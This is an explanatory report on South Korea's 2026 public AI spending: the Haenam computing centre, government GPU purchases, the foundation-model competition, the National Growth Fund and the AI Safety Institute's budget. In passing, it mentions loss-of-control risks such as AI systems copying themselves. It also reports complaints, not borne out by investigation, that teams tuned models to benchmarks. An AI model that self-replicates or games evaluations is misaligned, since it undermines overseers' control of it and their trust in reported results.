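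In January 2026, Kim (2026), in *[Gangnam Perspective] Government AI Infrastructure Project Still Lacks Momentum*, described the project as still at a standstill. The ministry did not name the group as preferred bidder until March, and the final choice came in May. The joint company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), started on 10 June, according to 안 (2026), in *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*, and building began on 3 August, about nine months behind the original timetable.

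The state gave up its majority, at least in the form it first proposed. Samsung SDS is KOACC's largest shareholder, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*, so no single public body can hold 51%. The public investors, including the science ministry and the National Growth Fund, may still hold more than Samsung SDS between them. The regional government's shares count as part of the private group's stake. KOACC's exact ownership is not clear from the reports of its launch.

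Most published estimates put the centre's cost at ₩2.4 trillion to ₩2.5 trillion, and Segye Ilbo's *해남서 ‘국가AI컴퓨팅센터’ 첫 삽… 대한민국 ‘AI 3대 강국’ 도약 시동* gives ₩2.4065 trillion. In March 2026 ZDNet Korea reported ₩4 trillion. That figure may combine two parts of the February 2025 plan, ₩2 trillion for the centre and another ₩2 trillion that the government hoped companies would invest in their own computing.

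The budget's share of the cost is much smaller than either figure. Equity makes up ₩400 billion of the ₩2.4 trillion, according to *‘대한민국 AI 심장’ 땅끝 해남서 뛴다* (서, 2026). If the public side still pays half of the equity, its ₩200 billion is about 8% of the total, and KOACC has to borrow or earn most of the rest.

KOACC may also get a tax credit. In its February 2025 plan, the state promised a credit of at least 15% on investment in AI infrastructure. If the whole ₩2.4 trillion qualified at 15%, the credit would be worth about ₩360 billion, nearly twice the state's probable payment for shares. New companies rarely have much taxable profit, so KOACC might wait years to use the credit.

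### What will stand at Haenam

The centre will have two storeys, about 17,000 square metres of floor space and an initial power supply of 40 megawatts. The government aims to install 15,000 advanced chips there by 2028, including some Korean NPUs. When building began, KOACC had applied for its electricity and was laying a water pipe. The electricity company expected to finish a new substation in April 2028. In May 2026 the regional government said the centre would be finished in October 2028. KOACC will offer some computing from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

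The ministry doesn't treat the figure of 15,000 GPUs as fixed. An official told reporters at the groundbreaking that it was a target from the original plan, and that KOACC would choose the newest suitable chips when it bought them. Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026) reported that the Samsung SDS group had based its bid on Nvidia's B200, but the ministry had not committed to that model.

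Money Today describes 50,000 GPUs by 2030 as a target for the whole country, though some reports say the centre itself will have that many. A national target fits the centre's power supply better. A supply of 40 megawatts for 15,000 chips is about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Segye Ilbo reported a planned expansion to 80 megawatts, which would be enough for 30,000 chips at the same ratio.

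Start-ups, smaller companies, universities and research institutes may use the centre. *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry promises them a "reasonable price", and KOACC plans vouchers and discounts for users who can't afford their own equipment. The announcements gave no prices. The ministry and KOACC had not agreed how much of the computing would go to public projects, though they were considering giving priority to government AI work and research. That decision matters because a company with heavy debts will want customers who pay the full price.

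### The GPUs the ministry buys itself

In February 2025 the ministry expected to secure its first 10,000 GPUs mainly through the centre. It estimated that this many H100s would cost about ₩0.8 trillion and would let ten companies use 2,000 each for half a year, five companies at a time. The tenders for the centre failed, but the government obtained the GPUs another way. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of the programme, told a meeting at the National Assembly in July 2025 that the government had worked to secure about 10,000 through that year's first supplementary budget. The actual cost was probably higher than the estimate if the ministry bought newer chips than the H100.

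The 2026 budget allocated ₩2.0841 trillion to computing, about a fifth of the government's AI spending that year. The largest part was for 15,000 GPUs. For 2027 the government proposed ₩3.85 trillion, most of it for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation or similar. The table compares these amounts with those of two other public projects, using the planned number of chips in each case.

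| Project | Money | Chips planned | Money per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixth national supercomputer, for scientists | ₩0.45 trillion | 8,000 | ₩56 million |
| Computing line in the 2026 budget | ₩2.08 trillion | 15,000 | ₩139 million |
| Computing line in the 2027 proposal | ₩3.85 trillion | 10,000 | ₩385 million |
| National AI Computing Centre | ₩2.41 trillion | 15,000 | ₩160 million |

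The figures in the last column are higher than the price of a chip because each amount also pays for other things, including the building in the case of the centre. The column still shows why a count of GPUs is a poor measure of what the state is getting. The budget line rises by 85% in 2027 while the number of chips bought falls by a third. A Vera Rubin chip can do far more work than the older ones, so the state's computing capacity may grow faster in 2027 than in 2026.

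The exact amount for GPUs in the 2027 budget that the Assembly passed isn't public. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* noted that the ministry released only a two-page outline after the vote. The outline gave a single figure of ₩4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and training for specialists. Those items came to ₩4.675 trillion in the proposal, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. If the ministry rounded down, the total may be unchanged. If it rounded to the nearest ₩0.1 trillion, the Assembly cut between ₩25 billion and ₩125 billion, and GPU funding is still above ₩3.7 trillion even if the whole cut came from it.

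SBS also reports that the 24.8% increase in the ministry's whole budget starts from ₩23.82 trillion, which already includes the 2026 supplementary budget. The supplement therefore added almost nothing to the ministry's total. Comparing 24.8% with the 18.5% reported in September would suggest that it added ₩1.2 trillion, but the 18.5% is the growth of the ministry's research budget alone, according to 유 (2026).

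It is less clear how many of these GPUs had arrived by late 2026 than how much money the Assembly approved. Kim Kyung-man spoke of securing the first 10,000, which could mean they had only been ordered, and the 15,000 for 2026 was a plan. At least some were in use by the second half of 2026, because the state was supporting model developers with GPUs by then.

### The 260,000 target

The government often cites a much larger number, 260,000 GPUs, which comes from its agreement with Nvidia. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) reported that the ministry included this target in a briefing to the president in December 2025 and linked it to demand in 2026. The 2026 budget was to pay for only 15,000 GPUs.

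The state could not buy 260,000 GPUs by itself. At the 2026 budget's ₩139 million per chip, they would cost about ₩36 trillion, more than the science ministry will spend in total in 2027. The government's target for national computing resources is 50,000 GPUs by 2030. If the 260,000 includes those, companies would have to buy about 210,000, or four-fifths of the total. This split is rough because the 50,000 may include chips that belong to KOACC. The supercomputer, the centre and the three rounds of purchases add up to 58,000 chips, so the government would pass its target if all of them arrived and counted towards it.

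The 260,000 figure is therefore mainly a forecast of private investment. It is a poor measure of what the state has bought, and setting it beside the institute's budget as if the treasury were paying for it would be misleading.

### GPUs for the national model teams

The state's project to build Korean foundation models shows most clearly what its computing is for. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which companies build other services. The government chose five teams in 2025 and has been eliminating them in stages. In August 2026 LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage reached the third stage, and Motif Technologies dropped out.

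Each of the three remaining teams will receive GPUs worth about ₩40 billion for six months, or ₩120 billion altogether. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, the ministry official Choi Dong-won estimated the figure by assuming that the teams rented the chips. The teams don't receive this amount in cash. If the chips come from the stock the ministry has already bought, adding the ₩120 billion to the purchase budgets would count the same GPUs twice.

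The ministry said the support would amount to about 1,000 GPUs in the second half of 2026, but didn't make clear whether this was for each team or for all three. The prices suggest it was for each. The assumed rent is ₩80 million per GPU per year if each team gets 1,000, and ₩240 million if they share 1,000. A separate programme in the 2027 proposal, which will give the whole population access to Korean chatbots, has ₩250 billion for all its costs, including renting about 2,000 B200s. It can therefore pay at most about ₩125 million per GPU for the year, so ₩240 million looks much too expensive unless the teams are using very different chips.

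The project is also one of the few places where the government measures results. In the second stage, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. The four teams averaged 22.5 of the 40 benchmark points, and none reached 30. The gap between the first and fourth teams was only four points, and a different team led in each of the three categories. After complaints that teams had tuned their models to the tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which ran some of the benchmarks, to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

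The final evaluation of the third stage is due in early 2027. After that, the ministry expects to link the project to a new one that aims to match the world's best models, and most of the ₩3.85 trillion for Vera Rubin chips is for this new project. Officials had heard complaints that the competition initially split GPUs among several teams and took too long to choose a winner. One team with 10,000 new chips could train a much larger model than three teams with about 1,000 each, but the government would no longer be able to compare rival teams to get some idea of whether its spending is effective.

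### Should the state buy or lease?

Lee Jun-seok, a legislator from the small Reform Party, challenged the purchases at a parliamentary audit of the budget ministry on 8 October 2026. He said OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, whereas the Korean government announces a purchase with every new project, and he suggested that officials feel pressure to buy something visible. He also asked whether Korea was becoming a "Jensen Huang republic", a reference to Nvidia's chief executive.

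The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, answered that the government had to consider uncertainty in economic security and that the state should own the basic equipment. The news agency Newspim reported no cost comparison from either of them.

The ministry's figures allow a rough comparison of buying and renting. The 2026 budget provides about ₩139 million for each GPU the state buys, while the assumed rent for the model teams is about ₩80 million per GPU a year, if each team gets 1,000. At those rates, rent would exceed the purchase cost after about 21 months. An owner also has to pay for electricity, staff and space, so buying probably becomes cheaper only if the state keeps the chips busy for two or three years. That is realistic for research users, who can work on older chips, but less so for a team trying to match the world's best models, because its rivals will move to the next generation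 sooner. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for the most expensive purchase, the Vera Rubin chips.

Park's security argument holds in a shortage. If Nvidia's deliveries slowed or GPU rents rose sharply, a state with its own GPUs could keep using them. But owning GPUs doesn't reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia for its next purchase. The original plan addressed this with a rule that half the computing centre's chips should be Korean by 2030, which was among the conditions officials considered dropping to attract a bidder. The centre will still have an area where Korean designers can test their NPUs, and KOACC intends to use the ones that perform well in its commercial services.

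Lee's claim that the state always buys is also too broad. The government has rented private GPUs for researchers since 2019, and planned to spend nearly ₩29 billion on this in 2025. The chatbot programme will also rent its chips. At Haenam the state will own shares in a company that owns the chips. The drawback is that the private partners will have a say in who uses them and at what price. Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, makes the opposite criticism to Lee's. Kim argues that private companies and foreign technology run most of what the public pays for, and asks what authority the public will have once the money is gone. Leasing more chips would reduce that authority.

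### Too much hardware, and too few officials

The National Assembly Futures Institute's complaint that public AI money goes mostly to chips and hardware applies most directly to these two programmes. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the institute compared this spending with an earlier programme in which the state paid for automated factory equipment that factories used less than expected. Counting installed GPUs could hide similarly low use, and a better measure would be how many hours they run and for whom.

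GPUs and related computing took 41% of the science ministry's AI money in 2026 and would take the same share under the 2027 proposal, although the total is 84% larger. The government has so far tried to change this balance mostly outside the budget. In April 2026 it widened the National Growth Fund's AI investments to include models and applications as well as chips and data centres.

Counting hardware and models separately overstates the imbalance, though. When Upstage trains a model on the state's GPUs, the budget lists the spending as hardware even though it benefits a model developer. The institute's objection to the kind of model is more convincing. It argued that the leaders in large language models were already too far ahead, and that Korea had a better chance in "physical AI", which controls robots and machines, because the country has strong manufacturers and no company yet dominates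 the field. The 2027 proposal includes ₩5.6 trillion for top-level models and related technology, seven times the ₩0.8 trillion for three large projects in physical AI, AI chips and data-centre technology.

Lee Jun-seok made a related complaint in October, saying the government had started a second project with a larger goal before finishing its first, which aimed for a Korean model with 95% of the performance of the best ones. Park replied that the first project was to produce a general model for wide public use, and the second a more advanced one. He said Korea couldn't give up on having its own AI, even if it could not yet follow the United States or China.

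In March 2026 ZDNet Korea found that only five officials ran both the GPU purchases and the computing centre. They also leased the GPUs to users, evaluated the results and planned research on computing infrastructure. The newspaper put the GPU purchases at ₩2 trillion and the centre at ₩4 trillion, which is more than ₩1 trillion per official. If the centre is counted at ₩2.4 trillion, the figure is about ₩0.9 trillion. The science ministry's whole AI office had 74 people, up from about 49 before a reorganisation, and some of its largest projects depended on temporary teams.

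The newspaper contrasted the 74 with 190 people in the interior ministry's office for AI in government. The interior ministry objected that most of the 190 work on ordinary digital services such as mobile identity cards, and that it may have fewer AI specialists than other ministries. It didn't dispute the number five. It also controls how many staff each ministry may have, so the science ministry can't hire more permanent officials without its agreement.

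## What became of the ₩100 trillion AI investment pledge?

Lee Jae-myung's campaign promise of ₩100 trillion for AI became a ₩150 trillion public-private fund for about a dozen industries. The government now plans to raise the fund to ₩200 trillion. By the end of November 2026 it had approved ₩32.4 trillion, about a quarter of it for AI companies and data centres. Most of that money is loans and share purchases, and less than 2% of it came from the ordinary budget.

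### What Lee promised

Lee made the pledge on 14 April 2025 while visiting the AI chip start-up FuriosaAI, the first official visit of his presidential campaign. "We will open an era of 100 trillion-won in AI investment," he wrote on Facebook, as translated in TechBriefly's *lee pledges ₩100 trillion ai investment for south korea* (2025). He said the government would spur private investment and raise its own AI budget above the levels of developed countries.

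The pledge, as worded, commits nobody to spending, has no end date and doesn't specify how much of the money would be private. During the campaign, The Asia Business Daily's *[Policy Analysis] 'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'* called it an "AI fund" and reported experts' complaint that the candidates' AI promises lacked concrete plans. After the election, the same newspaper's *President Lee Holds AI Roundtable in Ulsan* described the pledge as combined government and private investment.

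The science ministry first indicated the public share on 18 June 2025, two weeks after Lee took office. The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide* reported a ministry plan to invest ₩16.1 trillion in AI over five years, alongside the goal of ₩100 trillion from the public and private sectors together. If both figures cover the same five years, private investors would supply about 84%. The ministry's AI budgets for 2026 and 2027 already total ₩14.5 trillion, 90% of the amount planned for five years.

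### From an AI pledge to an industrial fund

The public half of the fund predates the pledge. On 5 March 2025, the previous administration announced a High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund to support industries in which Korea was losing its lead, according to the law firm BKL's *SOUTH KOREAN GOVERNMENT ANNOUNCES 「PLAN TO ESTABLISH HIGH-TECH STRATEGIC INDUSTRY FUND」* (2025).

Lee's government proposed a National Growth Fund of more than ₩100 trillion in its August 2025 budget. The ₩100 trillion figure was the same as in April, but the money was no longer only for AI and would also go to chips, biotechnology and other industries. On 10 September the government raised the target to ₩150 trillion, and The Korea Times' *Gov't expands national growth fund to $120 bil. to boost AI* (2025) described the ₩100 trillion as the amount "originally pledged". The Financial Services Commission, the financial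 regulator that oversees the fund, listed ten industries in *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), including vaccines, hydrogen, displays and defence.

The target rose again in July 2026, when the commission told Lee that it would expand the fund to ₩200 trillion over five years, an increase of ₩10 trillion a year (강 (2026), *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원*). The commission's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, repeated the plan at a parliamentary audit in October (김 (2026), *[국감 2026] 이억원 "금리 인상기 대비 국민성장펀드 200조원으로 확대"*). To reach ₩200 trillion by the end of 2030, the fund would have to approve about ₩42 trillion a year from 2027, slightly more than its 2027 target of ₩40 trillion.

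Even ₩200 trillion is small beside the ₩1,558 trillion total cost of the three regional industrial projects that Lee had presented in June 2026, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) on the president's website.

### How the fund raises and invests money

Half of the original ₩150 trillion, or ₩75 trillion, comes from the High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund. The Korea Development Bank manages the fund and sells bonds that the government guarantees. The bank must also contribute enough to cover the interest. The guarantee lets the fund borrow at a low rate, but it also puts the treasury at risk. If the investments went very badly, the treasury could owe up to ₩75 trillion, plus any interest the bank failed to cover.

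The other ₩75 trillion comes from banks, pension funds, other companies and individuals. They take part voluntarily, so the state has to attract them, which it does partly by taking losses first. Suppose investors put ₩80 billion into a fund and the state adds ₩20 billion on these terms. If the fund loses ₩15 billion, the state bears the whole loss. If it loses ₩30 billion, the state loses its ₩20 billion and the investors lose ₩10 billion.

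The fund buys shares in companies directly and puts money into smaller funds whose managers choose the companies (indirect investment). It also finances infrastructure such as data centres and industrial parks, and lends to companies at around 2% interest for factories and research. The table compares the five-year plan in the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) with the approvals in SBS's *국민성장펀드 정책성 펀드 7.2조 조기 결성…이달 본격 투자*.

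| Method | Five-year plan | Share of plan | Approved by end of November 2026 | Share of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct share purchases | ₩15 trillion | 10% | ₩3.69 trillion | 11% |
| Indirect investment | ₩35 trillion | 23% | ₩9.76 trillion | 30% |
| Infrastructure finance | ₩50 trillion | 33% | ₩8.31 trillion | 26% |
| Low-interest loans | ₩50 trillion | 33% | ₩10.61 trillion | 33% |
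| Total | ₩150 trillion | | ₩32.37 trillion | |

The commission said in 2025 that the fund would invest more than it lent. Infrastructure finance can be investment or lending, so the approvals so far meet that aim only if at least a third of the infrastructure money is investment.

Kim Sang-bong, an economics professor at Hansung University, warned in *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* that weak smaller firms might use cheap loans to replace old debt instead of growing. He wanted stricter selection and more direct investment. Several of the largest loans in November 2026 went to big companies for specific projects, which makes refinancing less of a worry. As with the chip tax credit, it is harder to tell whether these companies would have built the same projects without the loans.

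An investment committee and then a fund management committee decide on each project. A strategy committee of outside experts and officials advises on the fund's direction but has no vote on individual projects. A secretariat at the Korea Development Bank does the daily work, and ministers coordinate policy at a meeting chaired by a deputy prime minister. The fund aims to invest at least 40% of its money outside the Seoul area. By its launch on 11 December 2025, local governments, companies and ministries had proposed more than 100 projects worth about ₩153 trillion, slightly more than the whole fund.

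### What the budget pays

Sources give three figures for the fund's budget money in 2026. The September 2025 plan set aside ₩1 trillion, all of which would absorb losses first. ZDNet Korea (2026) found ₩200 billion for the fund in the government's ₩9.9 trillion list of AI projects. The ₩32.37 trillion approved by November included ₩473.9 billion of budget money, or 1.5%.

Officials most likely arrived at the lowest figure, ₩200 billion, by counting only part of the fund's budget money as AI spending. That is a fifth of the planned ₩1 trillion, close to AI's share of the approvals. The National Assembly also cut some policy funds from the 2026 budget, so the enacted amount may be below ₩1 trillion.

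The state can lose this money through special funds for individual savers. The first one raised ₩600 billion in May 2026 and sold out in five days. It invested through ten smaller funds, and *1차 국민참여성장펀드 3개월 수익률 약 0.5%* (송) reported that these together lost 6.48% in the three months to 11 September. The savers were still up about 0.5% because money from the state and the fund managers absorbs roughly the first 20% of losses. If all the savers' money was in the ten funds, the loss was at least ₩39 billion on paper, and it could shrink or grow before the fund closes after five years. Savers also get tax relief, which adds to the treasury's costs.

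The second fund for savers sold more slowly than the first. 서울신문's *반도체 ‘피크아웃’ 공포에… 2차 국민성장펀드 ‘완판’ 못 하고 마감* (2026) reported sales of ₩475.8 billion, 79% of the target, a day before it closed in October. The newspaper blamed a weaker stock market and fears that the chip boom had peaked. The commission said the comparison with the first round was unfair because it had restricted repeat purchases by savers from that round.

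The state, however, raised ₩7.2 trillion in 2026 for the funds for institutional investors, well above the ₩3.8 trillion it had planned. Savers were always going to supply only a small part of the private half, so the slow October sale matters mainly as a sign of how ordinary investors see the chip industry.

### What the fund approved in 2026

The fund's first seven large projects, chosen in December 2025, included the Yongin chip cluster and "K-Nvidia", a plan to develop Korean AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Investment of 150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund Targets Seven Projects*. The fund approved about ₩6.6 trillion between January and March 2026. In March it agreed to invest ₩640 billion directly in Rebellions, a start-up that designs AI chips. ZDNet Korea called support on that scale unprecedented. That investment was almost a third of the ₩2 trillion that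 the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026) reported for the whole AI sector from January to April.

On 14 April the commission announced a second round of six projects. One was "sovereign AI", meaning AI that Korean companies build and control. The others covered biotechnology and vaccines, advanced displays, future transport and defence, energy infrastructure, and an industrial area at Saemangeum on the west coast. Financial News' *National Growth Fund’s Second Round* (2026) put the total for all six at about ₩10 trillion. The sovereign AI project extended the fund's AI support beyond chips and can use both direct investment and infrastructure finance. A separate ₩500 billion fund is for smaller investments in AI and chips.

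By June the fund had decided to back Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage, which was one of the three teams left in the state's foundation model competition. 유 (2026) noted in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* that all three make models or chips, and none is mainly a service company. Lee's government was investing in FuriosaAI fourteen months after he made his promise there.

The largest AI deal with published details came on 26 November, when the fund management committee approved ₩2.2 trillion for HMG AI Factory, a company that Hyundai Motor Group set up. It will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group, which will use them for self-driving cars and robots. That is about ₩110 million per GPU, compared with ₩139 million in the state's 2026 purchase budget. Only the Hyundai group can use HMG AI Factory's GPUs, whereas smaller companies and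 universities can apply to use the state's.

The deal also shows what the fund's totals include. 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, gave the breakdown:

| Source of money | Shares | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund | ₩216 billion | ₩1,000 billion |
| Hyundai group companies | ₩224.8 billion | none |
| Private lenders | none | ₩763.3 billion |

The state-backed fund supplies 55% of the ₩2.2 trillion. The rest is private money, including Hyundai's payments into its own company, but the full amount counts towards the fund's approvals. At the same meeting, the committee approved ₩1.1 trillion of loans for Korean Air's aircraft projects, ₩530 billion for a Doosan plant that makes material for chip circuit boards, and smaller sums for hydrogen fuel cells and a video game developer.

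These approvals brought the year's total to ₩28.3 trillion, and a few days later the commission reported ₩32.37 trillion as of the end of November. Most of the increase probably came when the funds for institutions were completed, having raised ₩3.4 trillion more than planned. Their managers were only starting to invest in December, although some had begun after October. So the fund had passed its 2026 target of ₩30 trillion in approvals, but companies had not yet received much of the money.

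### How much is for AI

The commission's English announcements divide the ₩150 trillion by method but not by industry, so the best evidence on the AI share comes from the fund's first year. The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026), which uses another English name for the same fund, reports that support for AI-related companies reached more than ₩8 trillion by November, or about 25% of all approvals. The commission plans more than ₩10 trillion for AI in 2027, again about 25% of its overall target. At that share, AI would receive about ₩37 trillion of a ₩150 trillion fund, or ₩50 trillion of a ₩200 trillion one.

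The share for chips is harder to estimate because the AI total includes Korean AI chip companies such as Rebellions. In July 2026 the government also announced ₩16 trillion for six areas of physical AI, and 이 (2026), in *AI로 제조업 대전환… 로봇·반도체 등 6개분야에 16兆 푼다 [피지컬AI 투자 속도]*, listed chips as one of them. The Doosan plant and the Yongin cluster presumably count as chips only.

Whether Lee is keeping his promise depends on what counts as AI investment. The government's AI budgets for 2026 and 2027 total about ₩26 trillion, using the September proposal for 2027, and the fund's AI money for the two years adds about ₩18 trillion, making ₩44 trillion. If both continued at the 2027 rate, the total would reach ₩100 trillion in early 2030, a few months before Lee's term ends. This estimate counts every loan as investment and assumes that the fund pays out everything it approves. But it leaves out private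 AI investment made without the fund, and Lee's promise included private money. If chip plants also counted, Samsung and SK hynix alone would pass ₩100 trillion in under two years at their current ₩70 trillion a year.

### AI safety in the fund

The fund's announced investment fields, including the ten industries of September 2025 and the six projects of April 2026, don't cover AI safety, the evaluation of AI models, or assurance (independent checks that a system works as its developer claims). Eight of the 17 funds for institutions have a special purpose, such as investing in AI and chips, helping companies merge or supporting regional firms, but SBS's report on the funds mentions none for safety.

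The closest match to AI safety is "AI security", one of five AI fields that the commission chose for 2027. SBS reported on 1 December that the others are physical AI, sovereign AI, data centres, and the power and water supply they need. The Korean term, *boan*, is the ordinary word for protecting computers and data. It could cover products that defend AI systems against attack, which overlaps with some safety research, or cybersecurity products that use AI. The commission has given no separate amount for AI security, and expects to publish more detailed plans for AI finance in the first half of 2027.

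The same announcement did mention regular checks on the safety of AI models. According to 세계일보, these belong to the commission's other job, supervising banks and insurers. The commission wants to know whether the AI that financial companies use is reliable, and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a bad payment. The fund won't invest in these checks, which are a duty for regulated companies.

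A fund meant to recover its money is poorly suited to supporting a public research body like the AI Safety Institute, which has no shares to sell and could repay a loan only out of its own budget. The fund could still invest in private companies that test or audit AI systems, if any were large enough to need it. The government can also change the fund's list of industries. It added video games after deciding to revise the law, and it will add aerospace and quantum technology in 2027. NX3 Games, the video game developer in the November round, will receive ₩95 billion, about 13 times the institute's 2025 operating budget.

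## What money and staff does the AI Safety Institute have?

The AI Safety Institute had a budget of ₩8.9 billion in 2026, up from ₩7.2 billion for operations in 2025. It opened in November 2024 with seven or eight people and planned to grow to about 30. In September 2026, six of its staff were testing AI models. The government hasn't published the institute's budget for 2027.

### From the Seoul summit to the opening

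President Yoon announced the institute on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies in May 2024. His science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said it would open at ETRI. According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee argued that large language models could lead to medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell good applications from bad ones.

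Choosing ETRI allowed a quick start because it already had researchers and administrators and could employ people. Officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes, and committees worked out what the Korean one should do. The plan was ready by 18 October 2024, five months after the summit. The institute would have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology. Its offices would be in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, while ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* listed the institute's goals as improving the scientific understanding of AI safety, developing safety policy and helping Korean AI companies make their products safe.

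In June 2024 ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, told reporters that Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI research centre at Naver Cloud, was a candidate for director of the institute. The job went to Kim Myung-joo, who has led the institute since it opened. By September 2026 Ha was standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee.

The institute opened on 27 November 2024. The October plan was for ten ETRI staff, plus people on loan from other organisations. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported eight from ETRI on opening day, and ZDNet Korea later gave the starting number as seven. Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", but he described a wide field of work for so few people. It covered technical faults such as hallucination and bias, human misuse such as hacking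 and deepfakes, and loss of control, including AI systems that copy themselves.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. According to the OECD's AI policy database, the Act provides for an AI safety institute. It took effect on 22 January 2026, almost 14 months after the institute started work. The Act made the institute's position more secure, but the institute remained part of ETRI and still didn't control its own money.

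### What it means to be a unit of ETRI

ETRI's website lists the institute alongside its planning and administration divisions and its research laboratories, such as those for AI computing and telecommunications. The science ministry's budget shows a separate amount for the institute, so ETRI probably can't spend that money on its other laboratories. But the institute's director lacks the independent power over budget and staff that the head of a separate agency would have.

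Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party legislator on the science committee, objected to this arrangement in September 2026. He argued that a unit of ETRI would struggle to recruit specialists and to evaluate AI independently, and he wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over appointments. His concern about independence is reasonable, because ETRI develops AI itself and the science ministry funds both the institute and the Korean models it tests. Separate legal status would resolve the conflict with ETRI, but not the one with the ministry if the institute's money still came from there.

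Pay was a concern before the institute existed because Korea limited salaries at state research bodies and Bang wanted to recruit from companies that paid far more. Naver's chief executive earned ₩600 million in 2023, twice the salary of the head of the Institute for Basic Science, who was among the best paid in the state research system. On 26 June 2024 the government let these bodies spend their technology royalties on staff, and Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that this effectively removed the cap. ETRI gained the most, with royalties of ₩101.2 billion over three years, or about ₩34 billion a year.

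That is almost four times the institute's 2026 budget, but the royalties belong to ETRI as a whole. ETRI's other laboratories presumably earn most of them, because companies pay to use telecommunications or chip technology and have little reason to pay for a safety test method. So the institute can offer high salaries only if ETRI's management chooses to spend royalties on them. Five months after the rule changed, the press was still contrasting the institute with its British counterpart, which reportedly paid salaries of up to ₩200 million a year. Paying thirty people that much would have cost ₩6 billion, or 83% of the institute's 2025 operating budget.

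The institute also planned to draw on ETRI for staff, reaching about 30 people by combining 10 from ETRI with about 20 new recruits from 2025 onwards. None of the published plans gives a legal limit on staff numbers, so it isn't clear whether the institute has its own limit or falls under one for ETRI as a whole. The 30 has served as a target, and the budget is the most obvious constraint on going beyond it.

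The project-based system (PBS) for funding state research also affects how to read the institute's budget. Under it, the state pays part of a research body's salaries directly, and researchers earn the rest from projects they win. The direct share was 60.3% in 2026, according to 이, in *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. A researcher who costs ₩100 million a year would therefore bring in about ₩40 million from projects. The government is abolishing the system, and the direct share will rise to 70.2% in 2027 and 100% by 2030.

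If the institute's staff come under this rule, part of their pay could have come from research projects outside the operating budget. The change should give them more time for work that no project pays for, such as testing a new model at short notice. It will also increase the operating budget without adding staff. If 30 staff cost ₩100 million each, moving another 9.9% of their pay into the operating budget in 2027 would add only about ₩0.3 billion, or 3% of the 2026 amount.

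### The budget year by year

The table gives the published amounts for the institute and for the research programme that ZDNet Korea counted with it in 2025.

| Year | Institute | Separate safety research programme | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 (opened 27 November) | No figure published | No figure published | What ETRI spent on the first five weeks |
| 2025 | ₩7.21 billion, operations | ₩11.585 billion | Who received the programme's money |
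| 2026 | ₩8.9 billion | No figure published | Whether ₩8.9 billion covers operations only |
| 2027, government proposal | No figure published | No figure published | Both amounts |
| 2027, enacted | No figure published | No figure published | Both amounts, and any change by the Assembly |

The two amounts for 2025 add up to about ₩18.8 billion. ZDNet Korea took them from science ministry and National Assembly budget documents and reported the sum as the institute's total budget. The second amount was for a programme whose name translates roughly as "AI safety technology development for trustworthy AI that can coexist with people". The newspaper did not say who would carry out the programme's research.

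The institute probably did not spend all of the programme's money itself. It had 21 staff in the first half of 2025, so ₩11.585 billion would have been about ₩550 million for each of them, on top of the operating budget. Korean ministries commonly award this kind of research money to groups of universities, companies and state laboratories that apply for it. The institute may have won a share, advised on which projects to fund or only benefited from the results. The ₩7.21 billion operating budget is therefore the safer figure for what the institute had to spend in 2025, and ₩18.8 billion is better read as the ministry's combined spending on the institute and safety research.

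*AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) gives the institute's 2026 budget as ₩8.9 billion, citing data that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon's office. The data don't show what this amount includes. If it covers the same things as the ₩7.21 billion, the budget grew by ₩1.7 billion, or 23%. If it is comparable to the ₩18.8 billion, the budget would have fallen by more than half, which would be odd in a year when the national AI budget tripled.

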